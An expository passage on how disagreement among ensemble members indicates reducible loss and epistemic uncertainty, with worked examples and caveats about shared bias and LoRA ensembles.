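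Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also estimated the reducible loss without a floor, by measuring how far each model's predictions were from a stronger reference model's. The visible share again rose overall with size in all five families they tested, but its level depended on the choice of reference. This method also cannot detect errors that the reference model shares with the ensemble.

For the larger open models in the same test, the spread between members was better than the entropy of a single model's prediction for ranking contexts by how much reducible loss remained.

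### Using disagreement in practice

When ensemble members disagree widely, their average squared error must be large, because it equals their disagreement plus the ensemble's squared error, whatever the outcome. Forecasts of 11 and 15 degrees, for example, must have an average squared error of at least 4. Relying on one of those models would be risky, and averaging them is worthwhile. A larger model would probably also give a different answer than a single member. The ensemble's average forecast may still be accurate, and the disagreement alone does not show whether more data would help.

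Small disagreement between members shows only that retraining with another seed would change little. The members may still share a bias or have learned from the same unrepresentative sample. Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking bias separately, on held-out data or with expert knowledge, and treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. The lower bound holds for a single member but not for a large ensemble's average, because averaging removes most of the optimisation variance.

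Disagreement between members is more reliable for ranking inputs by uncertainty within one ensemble than for comparing models of different sizes or training recipes. Members that share a pretrained checkpoint, including those of LoRA ensembles, usually disagree less than independently trained ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence of low uncertainty. One way to judge whether to collect more data is to train on separate halves of the existing data, with several seeds on each, and compare the two halves' average predictions.
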